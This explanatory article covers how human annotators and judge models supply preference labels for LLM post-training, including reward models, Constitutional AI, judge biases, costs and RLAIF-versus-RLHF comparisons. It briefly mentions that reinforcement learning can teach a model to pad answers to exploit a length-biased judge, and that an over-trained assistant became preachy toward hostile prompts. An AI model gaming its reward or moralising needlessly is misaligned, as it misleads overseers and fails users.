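# Whether human annotators are still needed once models rate and label training data

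## What annotators contribute to training

A large language model begins as a program that predicts the next word of a text. Developers turn it into an assistant in a later phase, post-training, using requests, good answers to those requests, and judgements about which of several answers is better. Annotators are people paid to supply this data. They write, rate or label the examples that developers use to train or test models. Until about 2023, developers had few other sources. Since then, language models have been able to do much of the same work at a fraction of the price, which raises the question of whether annotators are still needed.

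Annotators do several jobs, and models have taken over some of them more than others, so whether annotators are still needed depends on the job. In 2023, for example, Meta stopped paying people to write answers but kept paying them to compare answers. The jobs are easiest to tell apart by following a single request through post-training.

### One prompt, from writing to comparison

Before training can start, somebody has to come up with thousands of prompts like "Write a polite letter asking my landlord to return my deposit, in under 150 words." *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how annotators wrote the first prompts for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, because customers of the older GPT-3 seldom phrased their requests as instructions. Some annotators invented tasks freely. Others wrote an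 instruction with several worked examples, or turned the uses that customers had named on a waiting list into prompts. Once an early version was open to customers, their requests supplied most of the rest. A model can also write prompts. In *Lecture 2* of a course on post-training, the researcher Nathan Lambert describes the usual method, which is to start from a stock of good prompts, often human-written, and ask a strong model for variations. When a model also writes the answers, this easily yields ten times as much training data.

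An annotator then writes a good letter, which forms a demonstration together with the prompt. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer adjusts the model so that it becomes more likely to produce the annotator's letter, word by word, when it receives that prompt. The words of the prompt usually do not count towards the training error, so the model learns to write answers rather than prompts. A stronger model can replace the annotator at this step by writing the letter for a weaker model to imitate. Lambert considers this the easier part of making synthetic data, since strong models already answer most instructions well.

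The fine-tuned model can now write letters, and it will write a different one each time. The developer asks an annotator which of two letters is better and records the choice as a preference label. Ouyang and colleagues showed each annotator between four and nine answers to rank, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's researchers used only pairs, drew the two answers from different variants of the model, and also asked how large the difference was, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better" or unsure. In either case the label is relative, so both letters may be bad or both may be fine. Lambert notes in his textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that a model can still learn from such pairs so long as the labels are good.

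A judge model, which is any language model prompted or trained to rate, compare or label answers, can take the annotator's place in this comparison. Some developers give it a constitution, a written set of principles to apply to every answer. Others give it a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for one prompt, which for the letter might include naming the sum owed and avoiding threats. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses preference labels from people, while reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses labels from a judge model. In *Lecture 7* of the same course, Lambert estimates that one human comparison costs $1 to $10 or more and that one from a model such as GPT-4o costs less than a cent.

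### From comparisons to a score

Even a million preference labels cover only a tiny fraction of the answers a model might write. Developers therefore use the labels to train a reward model, which can score any answer to any prompt, including answers no person has read. The reward model is typically a language model whose last layer has been changed to output a single number instead of a prediction of the next word. Annotators supply the labels but do no work at this stage.

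The step from choices to scores rests on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each answer has a positive strength, and the chance that A wins is A's share of the two strengths combined. Writing each strength as e raised to a score r gives

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If letter A scores 2.5 and letter B scores 1.5, the gap is 1, and sigmoid(1) = 1 / (1 + 0.37) = 0.73, so there is a 73% chance that an annotator prefers A. The chance is 50% with no gap, 88% with a gap of 2, and 95% with a gap of 3. Only the gap matters, so scores of 102.5 and 101.5 would also give 73%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how likely one is to beat the other.

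In training, the developer uses the formula in reverse, looking for scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The error for each pair is −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). If A's score is 1 higher than B's, the error is 0.31 when the annotator chose A and 1.31 when the annotator chose B. In the second case, the adjustment raises B's score and lowers A's.

All this assumes that people choose as the formula describes, which is roughly true at best. Lambert calls it "a useful approximation, not a law of nature". Christiano and colleagues assumed that one answer in ten was random, because people make mistakes at a steady rate even when the difference is obvious. Under that assumption, a gap of 1 means a 71% chance, and the chance never exceeds 95%, however wide the gap.

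The scores are also much more accurate for some comparisons than others. Meta's reward model for helpfulness scored the annotators' choice higher in 80.7% of pairs where they had marked one response "significantly better", but in only 54.7% of pairs where the difference was negligible, and guessing would give 50%. Part of the shortfall comes from disagreement among annotators. Those who trained InstructGPT agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so a reward model can't be expected to predict their choices much more reliably.

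Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, train the assistant directly on the preference labels, without a separate reward model. They still need someone to supply the labels, and *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), an analysis of the annotator's role, extends nearly all its argument to these methods.

### Reinforcement learning, automatic checks and evaluation

In the reinforcement learning stage, the model writes letters, the reward model scores each one, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring letters more likely. A penalty grows as the model drifts from its fine-tuned starting point, because the reward model is reliable only on answers similar to those it learned from. For InstructGPT, this stage used about 31,000 customer prompts and no new human labels. Reward models were invented to reduce the need for human judgments. Christiano and colleagues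 had found it far too expensive to have people judge everything a system does in training, and with a reward model they needed human feedback on less than 1% of it.

As Meta's model improved, its answers changed, and a reward model trained on the old answers became less accurate on the new ones. Meta therefore kept collecting human comparisons in weekly batches, using answers from the latest version. A judge model could label each new version's answers in the same way.

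A line of code can check the 150-word limit in the landlord prompt, so that part needs neither a person nor a judge model. A training signal from such a check is called a verifiable reward. Other examples are unit tests for programs and known answers for mathematics problems. Checks can also produce preference labels. A developer asks a model for the letter once with the word limit and once without, then marks the version that obeys the limit as better. Verifiable rewards were once a finishing step in training and are now a main part of it. Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, trace the name to the Tülu 3 recipe of November 2024 and credit DeepSeek R1, two months later, with putting reinforcement learning at the centre of training. Several 2026 recipes also train specialist models for fields such as mathematics and code, then use them as teachers for the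 final model.

No test or known answer can establish whether a letter asking for a deposit back is polite or likely to succeed. The training signal has to come from a person's judgement or a model's imitation of it. The dispute over annotators is mostly about tasks like this, although for other tasks a person may still have had to write the test or supply the known answer.

The last step is evaluation, where the developer tests whether the new model is better. For InstructGPT, the main measure was again annotators' preferences, this time on prompts from customers whose requests weren't used in training. Annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 in 85% of direct comparisons, and they even preferred a version with a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters. Ouyang and colleagues worried that the model had only learned the tastes of the people who trained it, so they hired a second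 group who had produced no training data. These annotators preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

A judge model can also score a test, and can do it overnight. Its scores are meaningful only to the extent that they match independent human labels, which people give without seeing or using a model's judgement. Comparing two letters for evaluation is therefore a different job from comparing them for training, even if the screen looks identical, because the developer uses the evaluation labels as the standard for judging everything else, including the judge model.

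### Why developers ask people to compare

A demonstration gives a model much more information than a preference label, because it contains a whole answer rather than one choice between two. Developers nevertheless moved most of their human effort into comparisons, because people can judge some behavior that they can't easily demonstrate. This reason goes back to work on robots and video games, in which Christiano and colleagues wanted to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. Few people could demonstrate a backflip by steering the robot's joints, but anyone can see which of two short clips looks more like one. Contractors needed three to five seconds per comparison, and about an hour of feedback was enough to teach the backflip.

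*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) explicitly assumes that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. If so, people can train a system to do things that they cannot do themselves. One exception given in the paper is a yes-or-no question, where judging a bare answer is as hard as answering the question. Evaluating is again easier than answering if the answer must come with an explanation.

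Two years later, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) provided evidence from language in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, which trained models to summarise Reddit posts. Annotators preferred the summaries from a model trained on comparisons to the human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries, the figure was 43%. The human summaries set a modest standard, since the people who wrote the posts had written them quickly, and the models trained on comparisons gained a little from writing longer summaries. But with length held equal, annotators still preferred the best model's summaries in about 65% of cases.

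Meta's *Llama 2* paper gives two reasons why it helps to train a model on annotators' choices between answers, rather than only on answers they write. First, annotators write in very different ways, some of them badly, and a model that imitates them all learns the bad writing too. Their choices between two finished answers vary less. Second, imitation limits the model to the level of the best writers, but people can recognise an answer better than any they would have written.

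Judging an answer is not always easier for a model than producing one. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 grade pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, with each pair shown in both orders. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of the 20 trials. In at least one case, it could solve the problem when asked separately but was misled by the wrong answers it was grading. Giving it a reference solution reduced the failures to three.

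### History: from InstructGPT to GPT-4

InstructGPT was trained when people still supplied the labels at every stage that needed them. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI, using a screening test that measured how sensitive they were to different groups' preferences and how well they identified harmful text. The researchers wrote detailed instructions and answered questions in a shared chat room. The contractors wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 training prompts and ranked model outputs for 33,000.

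By July 2023, Meta had shifted its annotation effort from demonstrations to comparisons. It stopped collecting demonstrations at 27,540, after its researchers checked 180 examples by hand and found, to their surprise, that the fine-tuned model's answers were often as good as the annotators'. It gathered 1.4 million comparisons, about fifty for every demonstration.

Anthropic had already used models to make the comparisons in 2022, under the name Constitutional AI, but most models were poor at it. Lambert thinks this changed between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and measurements from that year support this. Zheng and colleagues showed judge models pairs of similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Anthropic's Claude-v1 in 24%. When the researchers padded answers with a reworded copy of their own list,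 GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 wrongly preferred the padded version in 91% of cases and GPT-4 in 9%. On open-ended questions, GPT-4 agreed with human voters more than 80% of the time, about as often as the voters agreed with each other. The study also looked for self-preference, a judge model's tendency to overrate its own answers or those of related models. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people did, but there was too little data to establish self-preference.

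The 80% figure depends a good deal on which answers the judge compares. On Meta's own test pairs, many of them close, GPT-4 matched the annotators' choice on helpfulness only 58.6% of the time, compared with 63.2% for the reward model Meta had trained on their labels. Later models still found close calls hard. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025) compared GPT-4.1's judgments with votes from the public. When voters picked a clear winner, GPT-4.1 agreed 2,298 times and chose the other answer 1,102 times. It declared a tie, or found both answers poor, in only about 4% of the single-turn queries.

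In mid-2024 the newsletter Interconnects described a new standard training method at the large companies, in which models wrote most of the demonstrations and human work had narrowed to preference labels. It estimated that Meta had spent $10 million to $20 million or more on those labels for a single family of models.

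## How a language model rates and labels training data

Models have most directly taken over the job of comparing two answers, and a judge model needs no special training for it. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) used Google's general-purpose PaLM 2 models as judges and found the labels about as useful for training as human ones. They also described the labelling procedure in full.

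### Labelling one pair

Suppose a developer wants a language model to judge which of two letters asking a landlord to return a deposit is better. The prompt starts with instructions, which may simply ask which answer is better or may be as long as the rating guide a company gives its annotators. A few worked examples can follow. The prompt then includes the original request, the two letters marked 1 and 2, and an unfinished line such as "Preferred Response=", which the model should complete with a 1 or a 2.

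The developer can read the judge's preference before it writes anything, because a language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Suppose letter A is shown first, and the judge assigns a probability of 0.72 to "1" and 0.18 to "2", with the remaining 0.10 spread over irrelevant words. Dividing the first two probabilities by their total of 0.90 gives 0.80 for letter A and 0.20 for letter B.

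The order of the letters can affect the judge's score, so the developer swaps them and runs the comparison again. This time letter A gets 0.60. The average of 0.80 and 0.60 is 0.70, which becomes a soft label. A soft label keeps the judge's uncertainty, whereas a hard label would record only that A won. If the judge had given 0.80 to whichever letter came first, letter A would have received 0.80 and then 0.20, for an average of 0.50, which favours neither letter.

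Lee and colleagues also had the judge write out which answer was better and why, then added this explanation to the prompt before reading off the probabilities. With the short instructions, this raised agreement with human labels from 76.1% to 77.5% on summaries, and by a similar amount on helpful and harmless dialogue. Worked examples helped only on harmlessness. On summaries, adding eight of them to the detailed instructions cut agreement from 77.4% to 69.8%.

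The size of the judge mattered more than the wording of the prompt. With the best prompt for summaries, the largest PaLM 2 model agreed with people 78.0% of the time and the smallest 62.7%. Lee and colleagues compared the 78% with an estimate that human annotators agreed with each other on this data 73–77% of the time. That comparison probably makes the judge look better than it is, since they tested it only on summary pairs where the annotator was highly confident.

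### Training on a soft label

A reward model learns from the label of 0.70 in nearly the same way as from a human choice. Write d for the gap between the two scores, r(A) − r(B). The error, called the cross-entropy loss, now counts both possible outcomes, each weighted by its share of the label:

L(d) = −0.7 log sigmoid(d) − 0.3 log sigmoid(−d).

The slope of this curve is sigmoid(d) − 0.7. When the slope is negative, widening the gap reduces the error, and when it is positive, narrowing the gap does. The error is smallest where the slope is zero, which means sigmoid(d) = 0.7, or

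d = ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85.

The error is 0.61 at that gap, 0.69 if the reward model scores the letters equally, and 0.73 if it scores A higher by 2. Favoring the right letter too strongly can therefore produce a larger error than scoring both letters equally.

With a hard label the error is −log sigmoid(d), where d is the preferred letter's score minus the other's. This error keeps falling as d grows, so a single hard label always pushes the two scores further apart, however close the letters are in quality. Soft labels avoid this, but they help only if the judge's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that among all the pairs where it gives 0.70, the answer it rates higher is the better one about 70% of the time.

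### Constitutional AI

Anthropic trained a model on labels of this kind before Google did. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used a model in place of humans to write demonstrations and compare answers, but only for harmlessness. They started with an assistant that had been trained on human labels to be helpful and would also help with harmful requests.

The first stage produces demonstrations, each of which pairs a user's request with an answer the model has revised. In one example, the user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The developer then asks the model to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer. In its critique, the model points out that the hacking would invade the neighbour's privacy and might break the law. The developer then asks for a rewrite that removes the problem, and in the new answer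 the model advises against the idea.

Anthropic's researchers repeated the cycle of critique and revision four times for each prompt, drawing one of 16 written principles at random each time. They then fine-tuned a fresh model on all the revisions, mixed with ordinary helpful answers to keep it useful. The first revision usually removed most of the harm. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and large models revised almost as well without them, but the researchers kept them because they might make the model's reasoning easier to follow.

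The second stage produces preference labels. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A separate judge model receives the conversation, one randomly chosen principle and the answers, marked (A) and (B). Under one principle, the judge picks the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The researchers used the judge's probabilities for the two options as soft labels, which worked much better than hard ones. On a set of test questions, the judge's probabilities matched its accuracy reasonably well.

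When a model writes out its reasoning before giving a label, it usually names the better response in its explanation. The probabilities that follow are then close to 0 or 1, so the soft label is effectively a hard one. Models trained on such labels gave more extreme answers. Bai and colleagues therefore clamped every probability to between 0.40 and 0.60. By the formula above, the largest score gap a label could then imply was ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

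The reward model learned from 182,831 harmlessness labels supplied by the judge model and 135,296 helpfulness comparisons made by people. People also wrote 42,496 of the harmful prompts. Their only other part in labelling harmlessness was to write the 16 principles and the worked examples, about a page of text, which the researchers say they chose in a fairly ad hoc way.

The principles a model uses to label data are short and easy to change. When trained for too long, the assistant became preachy and told users "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in reply to most hostile prompts. The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, and its behaviour seemed to improve. If people had supplied the labels, the researchers would have had to pay for a new set after changing the instructions.

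### Scores, reasoning and filtering

A judge can also score each answer instead of comparing two at a time. For *UltraFeedback* (2023), Cui, Yuan and colleagues collected 63,967 prompts and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answer each one. GPT-4 then scored every answer from 1 to 5 for instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It received all four answers together, so that it would apply the same standard to each, and a description of what each score means. It had to give a reason for every score. Averaging the four scores gives each answer an overall score, and any two answers to the same prompt with different overall scores make a preference pair. The dataset contains about 340,000 pairs.

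A reward model trained only on these scores picked the answer people preferred 66.8% of the time, averaged over four sets of human labels. Adding human-labelled training data raised this to 71.0%. Separate scales also seem to have helped. When Cui and colleagues replaced them with a single overall score, accuracy fell from 65.2% to 62.0% on the one test set that neither version had trained on, though it hardly changed on the others. Part of the difference may be because GPT-4 saw the answers side by side when scoring them on the separate scales, but one at a time when giving overall scores.

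A score can also serve directly as the reward in reinforcement learning, without a reward model. Lee and colleagues prompted the judge to rate an answer from 1 to 10, averaged the possible scores weighted by the probability the judge gave each one, and rescaled the result to lie between −1 and 1. If the judge gives a probability of 0.5 to a score of 7, 0.3 to an 8 and 0.2 to a 9, the average before rescaling is 3.5 + 2.4 + 1.8 = 7.7. A general-purpose judge avoids a problem with reward models, which become less accurate as the assistant's answers change. But the developer has to run the judge on every answer the assistant writes during training, rather than once per labelled pair. Rubric scores can serve as rewards in the same way.

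Lambert writes in *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, a chapter of his textbook, that developers now more often let the judge model reason at length before stating its choice, instead of reading the choice from a single token. He adds that published training recipes seldom include models built specially for judging, because the leading general models have already been trained extensively for this work.

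Judges also filter demonstrations. A strong model writes answers to a large set of prompts, a judge rates them, and the developer fine-tunes only on those that pass. Lambert considers careful filtering crucial when one model learns from another's answers, and lists it as one safeguard against the loss of variety that can occur when models train on their own unfiltered output.

### Choosing which answers to compare

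The value of a label depends heavily on which two answers it compares. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 30 models answer each UltraFeedback prompt and tested rules for picking which two answers to label. The more elaborate rules use a reward model that predicts a score for every answer and estimates how uncertain that score is. For each batch, the rule picks the pairs, a judge model labels them, and the reward model trains on those labels before the next batch.

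An established method called double Thompson sampling (DTS) tends to give the judge two strong answers to compare. It draws a plausible score for each answer, takes the highest-scoring one, and repeats the draw to find a second. The researchers proposed two rules that instead favor pairs with contrasting scores. Double reverse Thompson sampling (DRTS) takes the highest-scoring answer from one draw and the lowest-scoring from another. DeltaUCB takes the pair with the widest gap that the uncertainty in the predicted scores allows. If one answer has a predicted score of 2, give or take 0.5, and another has 0, give or take 1, the widest possible gap is 2.5 − (−1) = 3.5.

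The researchers then trained the same starting model on each resulting dataset. The table shows the model's gain on four tests for AI assistants, where its starting average was 0.506, and a separately trained reward model's gain on RewardBench 2, where the starting score was 0.290.

| Rule for choosing the pair | Answers the judge rates per prompt | Average gain, assistant | Gain, reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
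| Two at random | 2 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Best of four random answers, and one of the rest (UltraFeedback) | 4 | 0.036 | 0.287 |
| Two likely winners (DTS) | 2 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Best and worst of all 30 | 30 | 0.111 | 0.318 |
| Likely best and likely worst (DRTS) | 2 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| Widest possible gap (DeltaUCB) | 2 | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| A large model's answer over a small one's, unjudged | 0 | 0.137 | 0.100 |

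Choosing two answers that were both likely to win did worse than choosing at random. The researchers think this is because two strong answers differ too little to teach the model much. With DRTS or DeltaUCB, 5,000 to 10,000 labelled pairs produced a better assistant than 60,000 pairs chosen at random or by UltraFeedback's rule. Reward models needed more data, and took about 40,000 pairs to match training on the full original dataset.

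The method in the last row of the table uses no human or machine judge. It assumes that a model with 32 billion parameters always gives a better response than one from the same family with 0.6 billion. This method gave the assistant the highest average, but it also produced by far the weakest reward model. The assistant's results dropped sharply when the researchers switched to two other training algorithms, perhaps because every pair came from the same two models.

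About half of DRTS's gain comes from one of the four tests, AlpacaEval 2, which a judge model scores. The gain on mathematics problems was 0.055, compared with 0.039 for the original UltraFeedback pairs. The method saves labels but not computing time, because all 30 models must answer every prompt before the rule can select answers. Melikidze and colleagues see the most promise in specialist fields and less common languages, where labels are expensive, but a model supplied the labels in their experiments.

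### Position bias

Swapping the answers is necessary because their order can affect a judge's verdict, and some judges are affected much more than others. In the PaLM 2 study, the largest model chose the same position in both orders for 18% of pairs, usually the first, while the smallest did so for 56%, usually the second. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found inconsistent verdicts in 76.2% of pairs for a small Llama 3 model and 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

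In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 models as judges, some released as late as March 2026. They presented every pair in both orders and measured how far the first position's share of wins departed from one half. The difference was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.083 for GPT-5.4 and 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model. The researchers had switched off built-in reasoning for seven of the judges, which might do better in normal use.

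A judge can score near zero on the measure that Norman and colleagues used even when order decides many of its verdicts, because errors in the two directions cancel out. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four judges compare summaries of news articles, with each pair shown in both orders. In one set-up, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120b chose whichever summary came first for 11.3% of pairs and whichever came second for 12.3%. It would score an excellent 0.005 on that measure, even though order decided nearly a quarter of its verdicts.

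How strongly a judge favours one position can also vary between tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored a modest 0.041 in the 21-judge study. But in *BayesJudge* (2026), which used summaries, its verdict depended on the order in 908 pairs, and in 794 of those it chose the second summary both times. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had only 142 such pairs and no strong preference for either position. The layout of the prompt can matter too. Zarei and colleagues found that judges tended to favour whichever summary was next to the article. Moving the article from the end of the prompt to the beginning turned DeepSeek-V3.1's preference for the second summary into a much stronger one for the first.

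Judges that score answers instead of choosing between them have a similar problem, because the prompt has to list the possible scores in some order. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tests for it by rotating the list until every score has appeared equally often in each position.

Averaging the judge's verdicts over both orders removes a constant bias toward one position, but it can't show which answer is better if order alone decides both verdicts. The soft label then ends up near 0.50, which teaches the reward model only that the answers are about equal. This happens most with answers of similar quality, where position bias is strongest according to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026). The survey also describes reducing the bias in training by rewarding the judge for giving the same verdict in both orders.

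Developers who use hard labels can record a tie whenever swapping the order of the two responses changes the verdict. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) combined this rule with written reasoning and a list of five criteria, and compared the models' verdicts with human verdicts on 400 pairs. Agreement rose by 11.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and by 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which reached 71.0%, the highest of any combination tested. The gains for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were too small to distinguish from chance.

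When Zarei and colleagues gave their judges the option "Equal" and changed nothing else, disagreement between the two orders rose in six of eight set-ups, often because a judge called a pair equal in one order and picked a winner in the other. Having the judge analyse each summary on separate criteria before offering the option cut disagreement by 44–65%, compared with judging on those criteria without the prior analysis or the option. But the judges then called half to two-thirds of the pairs equal in both orders, and picked the same winner in both orders for only 9–29%. Much of the improvement came from judges declining to choose, which leaves fewer usable preference labels. The study had no human labels to show whether people would also have called those summaries equal.

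### Length and formatting

Swapping the order of two answers does not correct a preference for long ones, because order does not change length. In the news study, the longer summary won 74% of the comparisons that had a winner. The researchers then made the summarising models rewrite their drafts until a word counter confirmed that each was about a tenth as long as its article. The typical difference in length between winner and loser fell from 13 or 14 words to about one, and the longer summary's share of wins fell to 57%. The longer drafts may have contained more useful facts, so bias does not necessarily explain all of the original preference.

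Norman and colleagues, by contrast, found almost no link between length and verdict. The correlation was below 0.011 for all 21 judges (1 would be a perfect link), and they suggest that the problem has faded since 2023. Soumik reached a different conclusion with a more direct test, using 50 pairs in which one answer was the other padded to nearly three times its length. An unbiased judge should call these ties. The share of verdicts for the long version minus the share for the short one was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4.

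Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore looks unbiased in one study and strongly biased in the other. Ordinary pairs differ in quality as well as length, which can hide a bias towards padding that is clear when the content is the same. Norman and colleagues warn against generalising from their single set of instructions. The padding test is more worrying for someone making training data, because reinforcement learning will teach a model to pad its answers if padding raises its score.

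Formatting had an even larger effect. When two answers had the same content, four of Soumik's five judges strongly preferred the one with headings and bullet points to the one in plain prose, with scores from +0.40 to +0.76. People may also find formatted answers easier to read, so two annotators compared 30 of the pairs. They chose the formatted version 57% of the time, while those four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The human sample is very small, but the difference is large. Self-preference is harder to remove because matching the answers' lengths or layouts doesn't eliminate it.

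### What a label costs

Lambert estimated in 2026 that a label costs $1 to $10 or more from a person and less than a cent from a model. At those prices, the 182,831 harmlessness labels for Constitutional AI would cost $183,000 to $1.8 million or more from people and less than $2,000 from a model. The price of human work stays roughly constant, while models become cheaper for the same quality.

The price of a model's label depends on which model is the judge and which precautions are used. In April 2026, the judges that Norman and colleagues tested cost between $0.15 and $5 per million input tokens, so a 1,000-token comparison cost 0.015 to 0.5 cents to read. Judging each pair again with the order swapped doubles the cost, and having the judge write out its reasoning adds more. Soumik's combination of precautions cost about 0.1 cents per comparison with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1.5 cents with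 Claude Sonnet 4, which agreed with people slightly less often. Even the more expensive option costs far less than a human label.

The price gap also makes choosing pairs carefully more valuable when people supply the labels. Cutting 60,000 human labels to 10,000 saves between $50,000 and $500,000. If a model supplies the labels at a cent each, the same cut saves at most $500, and generating the extra answers could easily cost more than that.

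Model labels are cheap but still contain systematic errors. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while model labels have low noise and high bias. Human labels still have some bias, since people also tend to favour longer summaries. But annotators' random mistakes largely cancel out as labels accumulate, while a judge model's consistent mistakes do not. Qwen 3 8B had the strongest position bias of the 21 judges and was also the most repeatable. When given the same pairs in the same order again, it returned almost exactly the same verdicts.

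## Models trained on AI labels compared with models trained on human labels

AI labels are cheaper than human labels, but they save money only if the models trained on them are as good. To find out, researchers have to train one model on each kind of label and compare the results. Measuring how often a judge model agrees with people isn't enough, because some disagreements are the person's mistake and others may hardly affect training. Most of these comparisons have used labels for one task, choosing the better of two answers.

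### What a fair comparison needs

Suppose a developer has 50,000 pairs of answers, and people and a judge model each label every pair. The developer then trains two copies of one starting model with the same method and settings, one on each set of labels. Any difference between the finished models should come from the labels, apart from chance. If the pairs also differ, the result is hard to interpret, because the choice of pairs alone can make a large difference, as it did in the ActiveUltraFeedback experiments.

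People who supplied none of the training labels should do the final evaluation. A model trained on a judge's labels learns that judge's preferences, including any bias toward padding or bullet points, so the same judge will tend to overrate it. Human annotators have such preferences too, which is why OpenAI hired a second group to evaluate InstructGPT.

Researchers also have to decide whether to compare equal numbers of labels or equal spending. Most of the studies below that compare human with model labels use equal numbers. At Lambert's prices, $10,000 buys at most 10,000 human labels or more than a million model labels, so if equal numbers of each give equally good results, the model labels achieve them at a much lower cost.

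### An early claim about crowd workers

In late March 2023, news reports claimed that ChatGPT labelled text more accurately than workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a website where people do small tasks for pay. The reports were about a draft by Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023), *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*. The draft was about sorting texts into categories, which is a simpler job than comparing answers.

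The final version of "ChatGPT outperforms crowd workers for text-annotation tasks" covers 6,183 tweets and news articles, most of them about how social media companies moderate posts. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and crowd workers received the same written instructions for tasks such as deciding whether a tweet was about content moderation or whether it favoured repealing a particular law. Political science students trained for the work had done the same tasks, and a label counted as correct when two of them agreed on it. ChatGPT's accuracy was on average about 25 percentage points higher than the crowd workers', at a thirtieth of the price.

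ChatGPT was also more consistent than the human annotators. Two runs at the default setting gave the same label 91% of the time, compared with 79% for two students and 56% for two crowd workers. But consistent labels can still be wrong, and the correlation between consistency and accuracy was only 0.36. When asked whether tweets from 2023 were about content moderation, a yes-or-no question, ChatGPT was right just 59% of the time.

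Turkopticon, a group of MTurk workers who campaign for better conditions, replied within days in *Beware the Hype* (2023). They objected that the study covered only tweets and had not been peer-reviewed, and that ChatGPT itself depended on annotators who had checked its outputs. They also worried that employers would automate the work without knowing how to get good labels, and would see workers as a cost to cut rather than as skilled people.

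The study later appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which answers the complaint about peer review, but the complaint about scope mostly still applies. Even with news articles added, the task was still sorting texts by a written codebook, which is very different from deciding which of two letters to a landlord is better. The study also used the students' labels as its correct answers, so its case for replacing crowd workers depended on human annotation.

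Other researchers soon reported similar results on similar tasks. *A Survey of GPT-3 Family Large Language Models Including ChatGPT and GPT-4* (2023) describes one study in which GPT-4 beat human annotators at labelling political tweets, and another in which open-source models beat MTurk workers. In a third study, GPT-3.5 beat crowd workers on one task and matched them on two.

### RLAIF against RLHF

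Lee and colleagues came much closer to the fair comparison described above. They started with pairs that people had already labelled. OpenAI's dataset had 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, and Anthropic's two datasets, one labelled for helpfulness and the other for harmlessness, had more than 40,000 conversations each. The largest PaLM 2 model then labelled the same pairs. The researchers trained separate reward models on the human labels and the model labels, and used each reward model to train the smallest PaLM 2 by reinforcement learning.

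New human raters judged the results on about 2,000 cases, with three people judging each case. For summaries and helpful answers, they ranked the outputs of different models without ties. For harmlessness, they rated each answer separately, because many answers were equally safe. Both kinds of training made summaries longer, from an average of 132 characters to just over 160. People tend to favour longer summaries, so the researchers also estimated the results for summaries of equal length (shown in brackets).

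| What the raters judged | Trained on model labels | Trained on human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summary preferred to the starting model's | 71% (59%) | 73% (61%) |
| Helpful answer preferred to the starting model's | 63% (61%) | 64% (61%) |
| Summary preferred when the two were compared directly | 50% (47%) | 50% (53%) |
| Helpful answer preferred when the two were compared directly | 52% (50%) | 48% (50%) |
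| Answer rated harmless (starting model: 64%) | 88% (91%) | 76% (78%) |

The raters had no clear preference between models trained on AI labels and models trained on human labels for summaries or helpfulness. On harmlessness, the model trained on AI labels scored 12 points higher, a statistically significant difference. It did so even though the AI judge had agreed with the human harmlessness labels only about 70% of the time, so many of the judge's disagreements probably did no damage, and some may have been improvements.

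Reward models trained on human labels were better than those trained on AI labels at predicting other human labels from the same source, by 5 points on summaries, 8 on helpfulness and 2 on harmlessness. The finished assistants showed none of this advantage. Lee and colleagues also trained reward models on two sets of AI labels for summaries, made with different prompts. These reward models predicted human choices 77.9% and 74.2% of the time, and the less accurate one produced the better summariser. Many later studies measure only the reward model's accuracy, which is evidently a poor substitute for testing the model it is used to train.

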